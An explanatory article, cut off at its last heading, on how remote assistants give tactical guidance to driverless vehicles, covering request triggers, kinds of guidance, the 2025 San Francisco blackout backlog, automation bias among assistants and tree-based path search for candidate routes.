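# Types of tactical guidance a remote assistant can give an automated vehicle

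## How a driverless vehicle asks a person for help

Remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice from a distance while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. Companies that run driverless taxis and lorries employ people to do this in operations centres, some of them overseas. When a vehicle meets a situation that its software cannot resolve with enough confidence, it sends a request. A person looks at the scene through the vehicle's cameras and replies, and the software then determines how to act on the reply. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company in the Google group, calls these workers "agents", while the lorry company Aurora calls them "specialists", Zoox calls them "tacticians" and Tesla calls them "operators".

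A remote assistant may reply with a simple yes, a path for the vehicle to follow, or a correction to how the software has identified an object. These replies enter the software at different points, so it helps to start with how the software drives without help.

### How the software drives

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, defines the vocabulary that most of the industry uses. It applies the term ADS only to a system that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. This task is the real-time work of driving, which includes watching the road, judging what other road users are about to do, steering, braking, and accelerating, but not choosing the destination.

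A driverless taxi's ADS drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and speeds engineers designed it for. One system might cover city streets in rain but not in snow. Driverless taxis work at Level 4 of the automation levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The newest edition (2026) has a short description of Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". So when a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not go on, nobody has to take the wheel. The ADS brings the vehicle to a stable stop, for instance at the kerb, and engineers call that stopped state the minimal risk condition. Stopping keeps the risk low, but it may strand a passenger or block a lane until somebody fetches the vehicle, and remote assistance exists largely to avoid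 this.

Inside the ADS the work runs through three stages, which Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, set out in simplified form:

- **Perceive.** Sensors collect raw data, and algorithms turn the data into a description of the surroundings: a list of objects with their positions and types, and a map of which ground is free.
- **Plan.** The software first settles on a behaviour (pass the obstacle, or wait behind it), then on a path, which is a line on the ground, and then on a trajectory, which is the path with a speed or time attached to each point.
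- **Act.** A controller works out the steering, throttle and braking that will keep the vehicle on the trajectory, and the actuators carry them out.

The cycle repeats continuously, and an error in an early stage carries through to the later ones. If the perception stage labels an empty bag as a rock, the planning stage will plan an unnecessary detour even though it is working correctly. Real systems don't separate the three stages this cleanly, but the division is good enough to show where a person's input goes in.

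### Tactical decisions, and who makes them

Engineers also sort driving decisions by their timescale. Strategic decisions concern the whole trip. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2020) lists trip scheduling and the selection of destinations and waypoints among them. A waypoint here is a place on the route, whereas in remote assistance the word usually means a point on the road surface a few metres ahead. Tactical decisions take seconds and concern manoeuvres, such as whether to overtake, which lane to take and whether to wait. Operational decisions take fractions of a second and include the small steering corrections that keep a car in its lane. The dynamic driving task includes tactical and operational decisions but not strategic ones.

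The remote assistance covered here is tactical because a person needs several seconds to look at a scene and reply. The assistant therefore can't help a car brake for a child, but can tell a stationary car which side of a lorry to pass on.

Three terms describe how much a remote person does. According to the summary of the 2021 standard in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, remote assistance means giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that meets a situation it cannot handle alone, while remote driving means taking over tasks such as braking, steering and acceleration. Majstorović and colleagues add remote monitoring, in which someone watches the vehicle and can intervene only in very limited ways, such as by triggering an emergency stop. They define remote assistance as help given in response to an event, with the ADS staying responsible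 for the driving task. Legal definitions vary, but engineers work with this distinction.

### A street with a lorry, some cones and a box

One example can illustrate all the kinds of guidance. A narrow street has one lane in each direction. A lorry has stopped in the right-hand lane, and cones around it close the lane. A vehicle approaching from behind can pass only by crossing into the left-hand lane, which carries oncoming traffic. A cardboard box lies just beyond the lorry, where the vehicle would steer back to the right.

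A human driver deals with all this in a second or two and hardly notices that it involves several separate problems. Three are problems of perception. The driver has to judge whether the lorry is parked or about to move off, whether the box is empty or full of something heavy, and whether the cones close the whole lane or only protect someone unloading. The other two are problems of planning, because the driver also has to decide whether to cross the centre line and, if so, what path to take. An ADS may handle any of these correctly without help, but it may also handle four of them and get stuck on the fifth.

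Cones and closures are still hard for driverless vehicles, even for the most experienced operator. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to step in (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### One request from start to finish

A request begins with a trigger, a condition that the developers have set as a reason to ask. In SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), guidance from an industry safety consortium, triggers are circumstances beyond what the ADS is designed to handle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example. Aurora was one of seven companies that replied in February and March 2026 to US senator Edward Markey's questions about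 how they use remote assistants. Waymo's triggers are broader than the consortium's, so its vehicles may ask for help when they are not stuck. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they ask when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed".

Triggers also shift as the software improves. Motional, a driverless-taxi company with its assistance centre in Las Vegas, told the senator that in 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles, the category into which the lorry and the box would fall. By early 2026 that share was down to about 6%, which Motional put down to better lane changing and avoidance. (These are shares of the total, so they leave open how many requests there were in either year.)

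A vehicle can request help even if nobody in the operations centre has been watching it. At Waymo, the ADS has to start the exchange, and assistants do not monitor particular vehicles for problems. Zoox staff do monitor the fleet, but they become involved in a vehicle's decisions only once a request comes in.

On the street with the lorry, the vehicle slows down, recognises that it cannot interpret the cone layout with confidence, and sends its question to a remote assistant. What it does next depends on the company and the question. The ADS always keeps the dynamic driving task, so it continues to watch the road and will still brake for a pedestrian. Waymo's ADS also keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an assistant replies, for instance because the lorry has driven away. A Motional vehicle typically makes a controlled stop and sends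 the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Aurora's lorries travel at motorway speeds, where waiting in the lane is a poor choice, so if no assistant responds, the ADS carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo sends each request to an available assistant trained and certified for that type of request. The simplest tasks are checking whether a vehicle is occupied or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. Assistants can open only the tools they are certified to use, and they have no access to the systems that enforce this limit. A separate Event Response Team, which works only from the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police. Tesla's operators likewise cannot connect to vehicles at will, since internal software assigns each connection from a queue. The industry has begun to write down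 common expectations for this workforce. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published in August, covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

The assistant who opens the request needs to understand a street that he or she may never have seen. According to *Fleet response*, Waymo's 2024 explanation of the service, the tools include live feeds from the vehicle's exterior cameras and a 3D graphical scene of what the ADS has perceived. If a box looks like damp cardboard in the video but appears as a solid obstacle in the 3D scene, the assistant can see what caused the problem. The assistant can also rewind the feeds to check, for example, whether the driver of a lorry in the lane climbed out a minute ago, which a still picture would not show. Zoox's tool also displays the ADS's planned actions.

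Waymo describes the exchange that follows as mostly questions and answers. In its example, a vehicle comes to a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and asks which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant answers "the right one", and the ADS continues driving with that information. For harder situations, Waymo says the assistant can exert more influence by marking a lane as closed, asking the vehicle to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposing a path. The average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter. That includes the assistant's thinking time and transmission in both directions, which takes only a fraction of a second.

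When the reply arrives, the ADS checks it against current sensor data. May Mobility, which runs driverless transit services, told the senator that its ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo described a recorded case in which an assistant suggested a route, the ADS detected a cyclist about to enter it, and the vehicle waited until the road was clear. On the example street, if the assistant correctly says that the left lane is free but a van then turns in from the far end, the vehicle should wait. These are the companies' own accounts of how they designed their systems, supported by selected examples, and they don't show how reliably the check works.

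If the assistant's reply resolves the problem, the vehicle drives on and the assistant becomes available for the next request, which may come from another city. If it doesn't, the vehicle stays stopped in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

Companies also keep records of these interactions. Waymo logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the assistance tool and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility writes its assistants' proposals into the vehicle's own log, so that an investigator can see the advice alongside the driving, and it turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations. Motional can train the ADS on path plans that a person has reviewed, with the aim of making the same request unnecessary next time.

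### Seventy people for three thousand vehicles

Waymo has published more figures about its remote assistants than most companies. Its *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The fleet was then driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an assistant's work corresponded to about 340 miles of driving and 34 rides.

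These ratios make it unlikely that people are secretly driving the cars. They are much weaker evidence of how often the cars need help, because we don't know how long assistants sit idle or how long a typical session lasts. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their assistants step in, and all seven declined to disclose it, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo objected that the raw number of requests would be misleading because most requests resolve themselves. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the share of requests in which a person's answer changed the vehicle's plan. The senator had also asked for that figure, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

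The fleet has grown since then. In an October blog post, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, Herger (2026) put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, and in mid-November Sataua reported more than half a million rides a week. Neither source gives a matching count of assistants, and Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so the ratio may now be higher or lower than it was in February.

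An average response time of seconds, with 43 vehicles to each assistant, also depends on requests arriving more or less independently. That condition failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that, for this request, the vehicles wait until somebody has dealt with it. At about 5 pm the volume of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some vehicles stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service.

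Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 vehicles that had spent time in the affected area. The vehicle eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, and staff or others had to retrieve it manually in the rest. The count overstates the trouble with the signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour. Waymo also noted that nobody can tell for certain whether the assistant's help had been necessary without an expert's review of each stop. Even so, the evening exposed a weakness in the arrangement, because a vehicle stands still for as long as the queue lasts unless it may resolve the question itself. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals.

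### The kinds of guidance and where they enter

Majstorović and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich surveyed published designs for remote operation. They mapped each design onto the three stages of the ADS, according to which parts of the software the person replaces or interacts with. Three of their six concepts count as remote assistance. The table matches these three with the kinds of guidance that companies describe, using the street with the lorry as the example.

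| Kind of guidance | What the assistant sends on the example street | Stage it touches | Term in the survey by Majstorović and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre confirmation | Yes or no to crossing into the left lane | Plan: behaviour | No separate term |
| Choice of a candidate path | A pick from several paths that the ADS has computed | Plan: behaviour, and so the path | Interactive path planning |
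| Drawn or edited path | Waypoints leading around the lorry and the box | Plan: behaviour and path | Waypoint guidance |
| Object reclassification | The information that the box is no real obstacle | Perceive | Perception modification |
| Temporary zone | The outline of the coned-off area, marked as closed | Between perceive and plan: the map of usable ground | Partly perception modification |

The last row fits least closely. The survey's term "perception modification" is based on a design in which the assistant draws a polygon around an object on the screen, and the ADS then treats that area as free space or as an obstacle. This is close to marking a zone, but a zone can also cover empty asphalt that the vehicle should avoid for some other reason, in which case the assistant isn't correcting a perception error.

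The other three concepts in the survey are forms of remote driving. Under direct control, the person steers and brakes from a distance. Under shared control, the person does the same, but the vehicle can override commands that would lead to a collision. Under trajectory guidance, the person supplies a path with speeds, and the vehicle follows it. Remote driving mostly requires a steering wheel and pedals, while all three forms of remote assistance need only a mouse and keyboard.

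Guidance that takes less effort from the person requires more ability from the vehicle. A remote driver can rescue a vehicle whose planning software has failed completely. An assistant who sets waypoints relies on the ADS to perceive obstacles and compute its own trajectory, which may depart somewhat from the points. An assistant who only picks a path relies on the ADS to have found a good one, so picking does not help if every path on offer runs into the cones. Correcting the label on the box helps only if the ADS can do the rest of the driving unaided. Each kind of guidance therefore suits a particular failure, which is why Majstorović and colleagues expect the concepts to coexist.

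The evidence for these concepts is uneven. The survey lists about twenty publications on remote driving but only six on the three assistance concepts, and only one of those six covers perception modification. The survey itself calls it an assumption that perception modification burdens the person least. Manoeuvre confirmation, the simplest kind of help, is not a separate concept among the survey's six, although companies rely on it. Motional, for example, told the senator that its assistants' input was "primarily approvals or suggested path plans".

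## Confirming a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes

Approving a proposed manoeuvre is the simplest help a remote assistant can give. The ADS works out a manoeuvre and sends it to the assistant, who approves or declines it. The ADS does everything else, including choosing when to carry out the manoeuvre. Approval takes little effort and requires sending almost no data. However, an assistant who may only approve or decline can't improve a poor plan or suggest a better one.

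On the street with the lorry, the vehicle stops and its planning software finds a way past through the left-hand lane. If the developers require the vehicle to ask before crossing the centre line, it sends the assistant its camera feeds, its 3D scene and the planned manoeuvre. The assistant checks that the lorry has parked, that the cones leave the left lane open and that nobody is standing in the road directing traffic, and then approves. The approval covers the manoeuvre but not its timing, so the vehicle waits until its own sensors show a gap in the oncoming traffic. If the assistant declines, the vehicle has to find another plan or stay where it is.

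### Lane changes and solid lines

Motional gave Senator Markey an example from a pick-up and drop-off area, where traffic is slow and the controls may be unusual. Once the vehicle has stopped and sent its plan, the assistant can approve the plan or suggest an alternative. In Motional's example, the assistant could suggest two successive lane changes, which would take the vehicle to an outer lane and past the blocked stretch without waiting for the traffic to clear.

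The alternative is nearly as brief as a yes, because the assistant only names two lane changes and the ADS still has to find the line, speed and gap for each. Since the Motional ADS checks its surroundings as it carries out a manoeuvre, it could complete the first lane change and then hold off on the second because a van has drawn alongside, leaving the vehicle in the middle lane. An assistant who asks for two lane changes therefore has to consider whether the vehicle could reasonably wait between them.

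May Mobility's developers decide in advance what the vehicle may do by itself, and anything beyond this "pre-approved driving behavior" needs a person's agreement. Remote assistants can only suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside those limits. The ADS can still reject the choice, so an unusual manoeuvre goes ahead only when both the person and the software accept it. A Motional vehicle requests approval because a situation is ambiguous, whereas a May Mobility vehicle could in principle need approval even when it interprets the street perfectly. May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands, which matters particularly for approvals because one given when the street was empty should not remain valid once the street has filled up.

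Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction is an obvious candidate for such a rule. Traffic law in many places forbids crossing a solid centre line unless something blocks the lane. It takes judgement to tell whether a stationary lorry is blocking the lane or waiting at the back of a queue, and a vehicle that mistakes a queue for an obstruction ends up on the wrong side of the road beside traffic that is about to move.

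None of the seven companies gave the senator an example of exactly this approval. The nearest thing is in a patent application from Zoox. Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues (2022), in *Interactions Between Vehicle And Teleoperations System*, describe a vehicle that drives inside a "driving corridor", a strip of road with virtual boundaries that the software derives from its sensors and its map. The exchange runs as follows:

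1. The ADS attaches a confidence level to its trajectory, based on the probability that the vehicle will get past the stretch of road ahead.
2. When the confidence falls below a set threshold, the vehicle sends its sensor data and a request for guidance.
3. The assistant's reply can alter the boundary of the corridor, in some versions by the smallest amount that still lets the vehicle through.
4. The ADS computes new trajectories inside the altered corridor, each with its own confidence level, and takes the one with the highest.
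5. In another version, the assistant confirms or declines the revised trajectory. After a decline, the ADS turns to an alternative among the trajectories it has proposed.

On the example street, the boundary would bulge out over the centre line beside the lorry and return to the right-hand lane beyond the box. In the patent application, the vehicle has another plan ready if the assistant says no, rather than simply standing still, which is more detail than the companies' letters give. But companies file patents to protect ideas they may never use, so the application doesn't establish that Zoox's vehicles work this way.

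### Facts and permissions

A yes from the remote assistant can either supply a fact or grant permission. If the question is whether the lorry has parked, the ADS adds the fact to its description of the street and plans again, and the new plan may or may not involve passing the lorry. If the question is whether the vehicle may cross the solid line, a yes grants permission, so the ADS lifts a restriction on one manoeuvre without changing its description of the street.

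| Question to the assistant | What a yes gives | What the ADS does with it | What it has if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the lorry parked? | A fact | Treats the lorry as a fixed obstacle and plans again | Its own estimate |
| Is this traffic light out of order? | A fact | Applies the rule for a dead signal | Its own estimate |
| May the vehicle cross the solid line here? | Permission | Crosses when it finds a gap | A closed line |
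| May it make these two lane changes? | Permission | Makes each one when it finds a gap | Its present lane |

Facts an assistant confirms tend to stay valid longer than permissions. A lorry that has parked will probably still be there in half a minute, while permission to use the left-hand lane may be out of date as soon as a van turns in at the far end. A mistaken fact can also affect more of the vehicle's decisions. If an assistant wrongly confirms that the lorry has parked, the ADS may rely on that for everything it does next, including how close it passes. A wrong permission affects one manoeuvre, and the vehicle's collision checks still cover its most dangerous part. Those checks give less protection against a manoeuvre that is illegal or foolish but meets no other vehicle.

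Real requests often combine a question of fact with a request for permission, as when a Waymo vehicle at a dark traffic light sends a request to confirm whether it is safe and appropriate to proceed. Whether proceeding is appropriate depends on whether the signal is out or is showing a red light that the cameras have missed. Safety depends on cross traffic, which changes from second to second and which the ADS has to assess anyway. The assistant's answer is therefore useful mostly for establishing whether the signal is out, although it sounds like permission.

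Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to the way companies play down such answers. Waymo has described an assistant's information as just one additional input. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and that a person who supplies the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. His comparison goes too far, because a pedal acts continuously and an assistant answers once. But he is right that a small input can have a large effect. If the vehicle is waiting only for the colour of the light, the person who supplies it has in practice decided whether the vehicle goes.

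### When no answer comes

Every request for confirmation needs a rule for what the vehicle does if nobody replies. It can hold its position, carry on without the assistant's input, or go somewhere safe and stop. Aurora's lorries go somewhere safe and stop when they are on a freeway. If the connection fails during a session, Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one. When traffic lights were out in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles held their position.

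Holding until the assistant answers is usually the cautious choice for a single vehicle at a quiet junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith doubts that holding always fits the Level 4 label. He considers a system properly Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it merely pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably the better classification. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system prompts them. The label matters less to other people at the junction than how the vehicle behaves. If it cannot leave a traffic lane until the assistant answers, it depends on the assistant however good its sensors are.

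The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 showed that dependence, with 1,593 long stops among 829 Waymo vehicles. Some signals had been dark since noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. In a blog post that Smith quotes, Waymo reported that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently cope with a dead traffic light. The difference at about 5 pm was the number of requests.

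Dark signals did not cause all of the stops, and even if they had, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. Some of the few vehicles that somebody had to retrieve were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two vehicles that emergency workers had moved by hand, but it declined to speculate about those workers' experience that evening.

Smith wrote within days of the event and labelled his explanations as speculation. He suggested that the power cut might have severed the wireless links, the vehicles might have rejected everything the assistants recommended, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo later described a spike in requests and a backlog, which is consistent with more requests than the assistants could handle, whether because of poor management or too few people. Poor wireless connections may have made matters worse, since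 the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026).

### How a queue gets out of hand

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived per minute or how long each answer took, so every number in this example except the 70 assistants is invented. Suppose all 70 are free to deal with dark signals and each answer takes 20 seconds. Each assistant can then answer three requests a minute, and together they can answer 210.

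If 200 requests arrive each minute, the staff can keep up, because they can answer 210. Some vehicles still wait because requests arrive unevenly, but if requests arrive independently and answer times vary at random around 20 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only three or four seconds. If the rate rises to 260 a minute, the backlog grows by 50 requests each minute and reaches 500 after ten minutes. The last of these waits 500 ÷ 210, or about 2.4 minutes, before an assistant opens it. Even a vehicle that asks seven minutes into the surge stands for two minutes, including the 20 seconds for its answer, which is when California's regulator starts to count a stoppage.

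A 30% rise in requests therefore lengthens the wait from seconds to minutes, and the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. If the rate then drops back to 200 a minute, the staff can handle only ten extra requests a minute, so they need 50 minutes to clear the backlog of 500.

This arithmetic leaves out two effects that would work in opposite directions in a real fleet. A vehicle that is already waiting doesn't send a second request about the same junction, so demand falls as more of the fleet stops. (Five hundred waiting vehicles would be 60% of the 829.) But stopped vehicles can also block each other, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in pictures of the jams. An assistant who answers strictly in order of arrival may release a vehicle while the one blocking it is still far down the queue. Smith proposes treating the stuck vehicles as one system and freeing them in an order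 that lets the street clear.

More assistants would help, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle on every day without a power cut. Changing the default is cheaper. Suppose vehicles in the same example may proceed under the rule for dead signals after waiting 30 seconds. The queue then stops growing at about 130 requests. Assistants still answer 210 requests a minute, and the other 50 vehicles, roughly one in five, proceed without an answer.

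Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, told a federal safety forum that the company had learned to identify areas or times when the extra caution is no longer appropriate. In those cases, Axios reported, the car should "trust its opinion and proceed" even without a response, treating the junction as a four-way stop and yielding to other traffic. Waymo can now also mark a region that has lost power for its vehicles, which reduces the number of requests.

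This removes a safety check when conditions are worst, but the check is worth much less in a blackout. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ADS mistakes a working signal for a dead one once in 100,000 signals and never overlooks a dead one. On an ordinary day, perhaps one signal in 10,000 is out. Among 100,000 signals, the ADS then reports about eleven as dead, one of which is working. Crossing without asking would be reckless, since it could mean running a red light once in every eleven cases. In a district where half the signals are out, the same ADS reports about 50,000 of every 100,000 signals as dead, with an average of half an error, which is one error in 100,000 reports. An assistant's confirmation then adds almost no safety and takes as long as before.

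The argument works for facts that many vehicles share. For example, a hundred requests about dark signals in one district are good evidence of a power cut. It does not work for requests to cross solid lines on a hundred different streets, because the number of requests is not evidence of whether any one crossing is a good idea. A vehicle that has received no permission should therefore generally stay behind the line or find somewhere to stop.

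### A wrong answer at a red light

A prompt answer can still be wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo vehicle waiting at a red light in San Francisco started to move forward. According to the crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA (2024), the US road-safety regulator, as the vehicle entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the vehicle. Neither the rider nor the moped touched the vehicle, and the report lists no injuries. Waymo filed the report because its passenger thought the moped might have been damaged.

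The crash report does not explain why the vehicle moved off on red. According to the news article *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Waymo blamed an incorrect prompt from a remote assistant for one of its vehicles running a red light in 2024. The article gives no month, but the two accounts very probably concern the same event. Koopman also refers to a reported Waymo mishap in which an assistant supplied the colour of a traffic light. Neither the vehicle's exact question nor what the assistant saw before answering is public.

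If Waymo's explanation is right, the case shows which errors the vehicle's own checks can catch. The ADS reacted to the moped because it can detect and brake for a moped on a crossing course regardless of what it has been told. It evidently did not overrule the assistant about the light. A vehicle asks about a light when its own reading is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a confident answer. The check therefore protected better against a collision than against the mistake that had led to the danger. The ADS braked in time, but the rider still fell while reacting to a vehicle that should not have been there.

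Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, points to a second such case, in which US accident investigators made a preliminary finding that a remote operator's mistake contributed to a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus. Two cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and the companies haven't published how many proposals their assistants approve or what share they decline.

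### Approving too readily

An assistant who approves nearly everything adds delay and very little safety. Waymo's vehicles request confirmation even when they could confidently proceed, so approval is presumably correct most of the time, and an assistant who has correctly approved a hundred proposals in a row may look less closely at the next. Psychologists call this general tendency automation bias. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, such as a proposal to change into a closed lane. It also leads to errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine has not flagged, such as a worker missing from the vehicle's 3D scene.

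There seems to be no published study of how readily remote assistants approve what a vehicle proposes, so the evidence has to come from other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in aviation and task monitoring that found both kinds of error, and notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online gig workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this type.

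Remote assistants look more like the experts. They are trained for the task and do it for a living, and their employers audit them. But unlike most experts, they face a steady stream of similar questions and pressure to answer within seconds. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, theory predicts that time pressure makes the bias worse because a hurried person has less attention to spare, but the findings disagree and may depend on the task.

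The way companies measure performance could make assistants more or less likely to approve a proposed manoeuvre. Motional evaluates assistants on whether they complete interactions successfully and how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Waymo measures correctness as well as handling time, and an assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before returning to live work. Measuring speed alone would reward quick approvals, because approving a request normally closes it faster than rejecting it. Penalising mistakes counters that incentive, provided the company also notices bad approvals that had no consequences.

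When an assistant approves a bad manoeuvre, the log doesn't show whether the vehicle's proposal swayed them or they would have misjudged the street anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* separates the two with a measure from earlier medical research, which counts cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. This requires a record of the first judgement, which a company could get in training by showing assistants recorded scenes with the vehicle's plan hidden, asking what they would do, and then revealing a plan that is sometimes deliberately bad.

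The same order of events may also work as a remedy, since research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable because they can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For a proposed lane change, this favours drawing the planned path on the live video rather than giving a written reason, because the assistant can see at a glance whether the path runs into the cones.

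Deciding first takes longer, however. If it added five seconds to each 20-second answer in the invented example, the 70 assistants would clear 168 requests a minute instead of 210. They would then fall behind when 200 requests arrived each minute, a load they had handled with an average wait of a few seconds. A company could limit the delay by asking for an independent judgement only on a random sample of requests, or only where wrongly approving the manoeuvre would be dangerous, such as at a traffic light that may be red.

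## Choosing among paths the vehicle has computed

The ADS can compute several candidate paths for the assistant to choose from, rather than a single plan to approve. The assistant only has to reply with the number of a path, which is as brief as a yes, but the reply can determine which side of the lorry the vehicle passes on. The ADS still handles speed and timing.

The method was a response to problems with an earlier form of remote control, in which a person used a steering wheel and pedals to plot the vehicle's course one short piece at a time. Hosseini (2018) reports in *Conception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems for Precise and Safe Control* that on bends, the curves people produced with the wheel didn't fit the road, so they had to stop the car, plot a short piece, send it and start again. Hosseini proposed that software find a path and draw it over the camera picture, so that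 the person could accept it by pressing a button. Schitz later developed a faster version at BMW, described in *Conception of Control Paradigms for Teleoperated Driving Tasks in Urban Environments* (2022). According to Majstorović and colleagues, the company Ottopia has demonstrated the same idea in Tel Aviv.

### Growing a tree of paths

The search starts from an occupancy grid, a map that divides the area around the vehicle into small cells and labels each one as free, occupied or unknown. The vehicle fills in the grid using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The grids Schitz recorded for a related experiment had 1,536 cells on each side, each 15 cm wide, so a grid covered a square about 230 metres across.

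Many search methods look for the shortest way to a known target. Hosseini wanted one that would work without a digital map, and so without a target, and chose the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). This method starts at the vehicle and grows branches towards random points until they spread through the free space. In Schitz's version, each round of growth has four steps:

1. The software picks a random point within a set range of distances and angles from the vehicle.
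2. It chooses the place in the tree to grow from. Each place has a score that combines the steering needed to reach it, the length of its branch and its distance from the random point, and the lowest score wins.
3. It simulates up to five short moves from that place, each with a different steering angle.
4. It checks positions along each move against the grid and discards any move that hits an obstacle.

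The simulated moves follow the geometry of a car, so no branch can slide sideways or turn on the spot. For a step of length *l*, a wheelbase *L* and a steering angle δ, the heading changes by *l* tan δ / *L*. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and the front wheels at 20 degrees, a one-metre step turns the car by about 7 degrees along a circle with a radius of 7.7 metres. The tree stops growing once it contains enough paths of a set length or the software has used up its attempts. If no path leads forward, the software also searches behind the vehicle.

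Many of the resulting paths are nearly identical, and nobody could choose among all of them in a few seconds, so clustering methods sort them into groups. Hosseini used k-means, which divides items into a fixed number of groups by assigning each one to the nearest group centre. Schitz used DBSCAN, which forms a group wherever items lie close together and sets isolated ones aside, so the number of groups depends on the street. The software then offers the best path from each group. At one junction in Schitz's tests, this reduced a dense tree of paths to three choices.

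### Smoothing the path

An RRT produces paths that a car can follow, but they may contain needless turns. A second stage therefore adjusts the points of a path until a cost function reaches a minimum. Hosseini's is typical:

$$J = w_1\sum_{k=0}^{N}\varphi(x_k,y_k)+\frac{w_2}{2}\left[(x_N-x_z)^2+(y_N-y_z)^2\right]+\frac{w_3}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(u_k-u_{k-1})^2$$

The path runs through the points $(x_k, y_k)$, and φ gives each point a penalty that keeps the path away from obstacles. The middle term grows as the end of the path moves away from $(x_z, y_z)$, the endpoint the tree originally found. The last term penalises changes in the steering angle *u* from one point to the next. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the relative importance of the three terms. A larger $w_1$ keeps the car farther from the lorry, while a larger $w_3$ makes the steering gentler but may bring the car closer to the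 cones.

Schitz used a modified version of CHOMP, a method from robotics that improves a path in repeated small steps. Its obstacle penalty is zero beyond a chosen distance ε. At a smaller distance *d*, the penalty is (ε − *d*)²/2ε. If ε is one metre, the penalty is 0.125 for a point half a metre from the cones and 0.5 for a point touching them. The penalty continues to rise inside an obstacle, reaching 1 at a depth of half a metre, so the software can start with a path that runs into an obstacle and push the path out.

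Schitz's software keeps adjusting the path after the person has chosen it, whereas Hosseini's smooths the candidates before the person sees them. In one drive with a real car using Schitz's method, the person chose a right turn into a side street that was only partly visible. An obstacle came into view during the turn, and the software moved the path around it without another request. Finding the paths took 11 milliseconds on average and smoothing took 8, so computing time does not limit the method. Schitz describes only two scenarios, which show that the method runs in a real car but not how often its shortlist contains a usable path.

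### A loading bay beside the lorry

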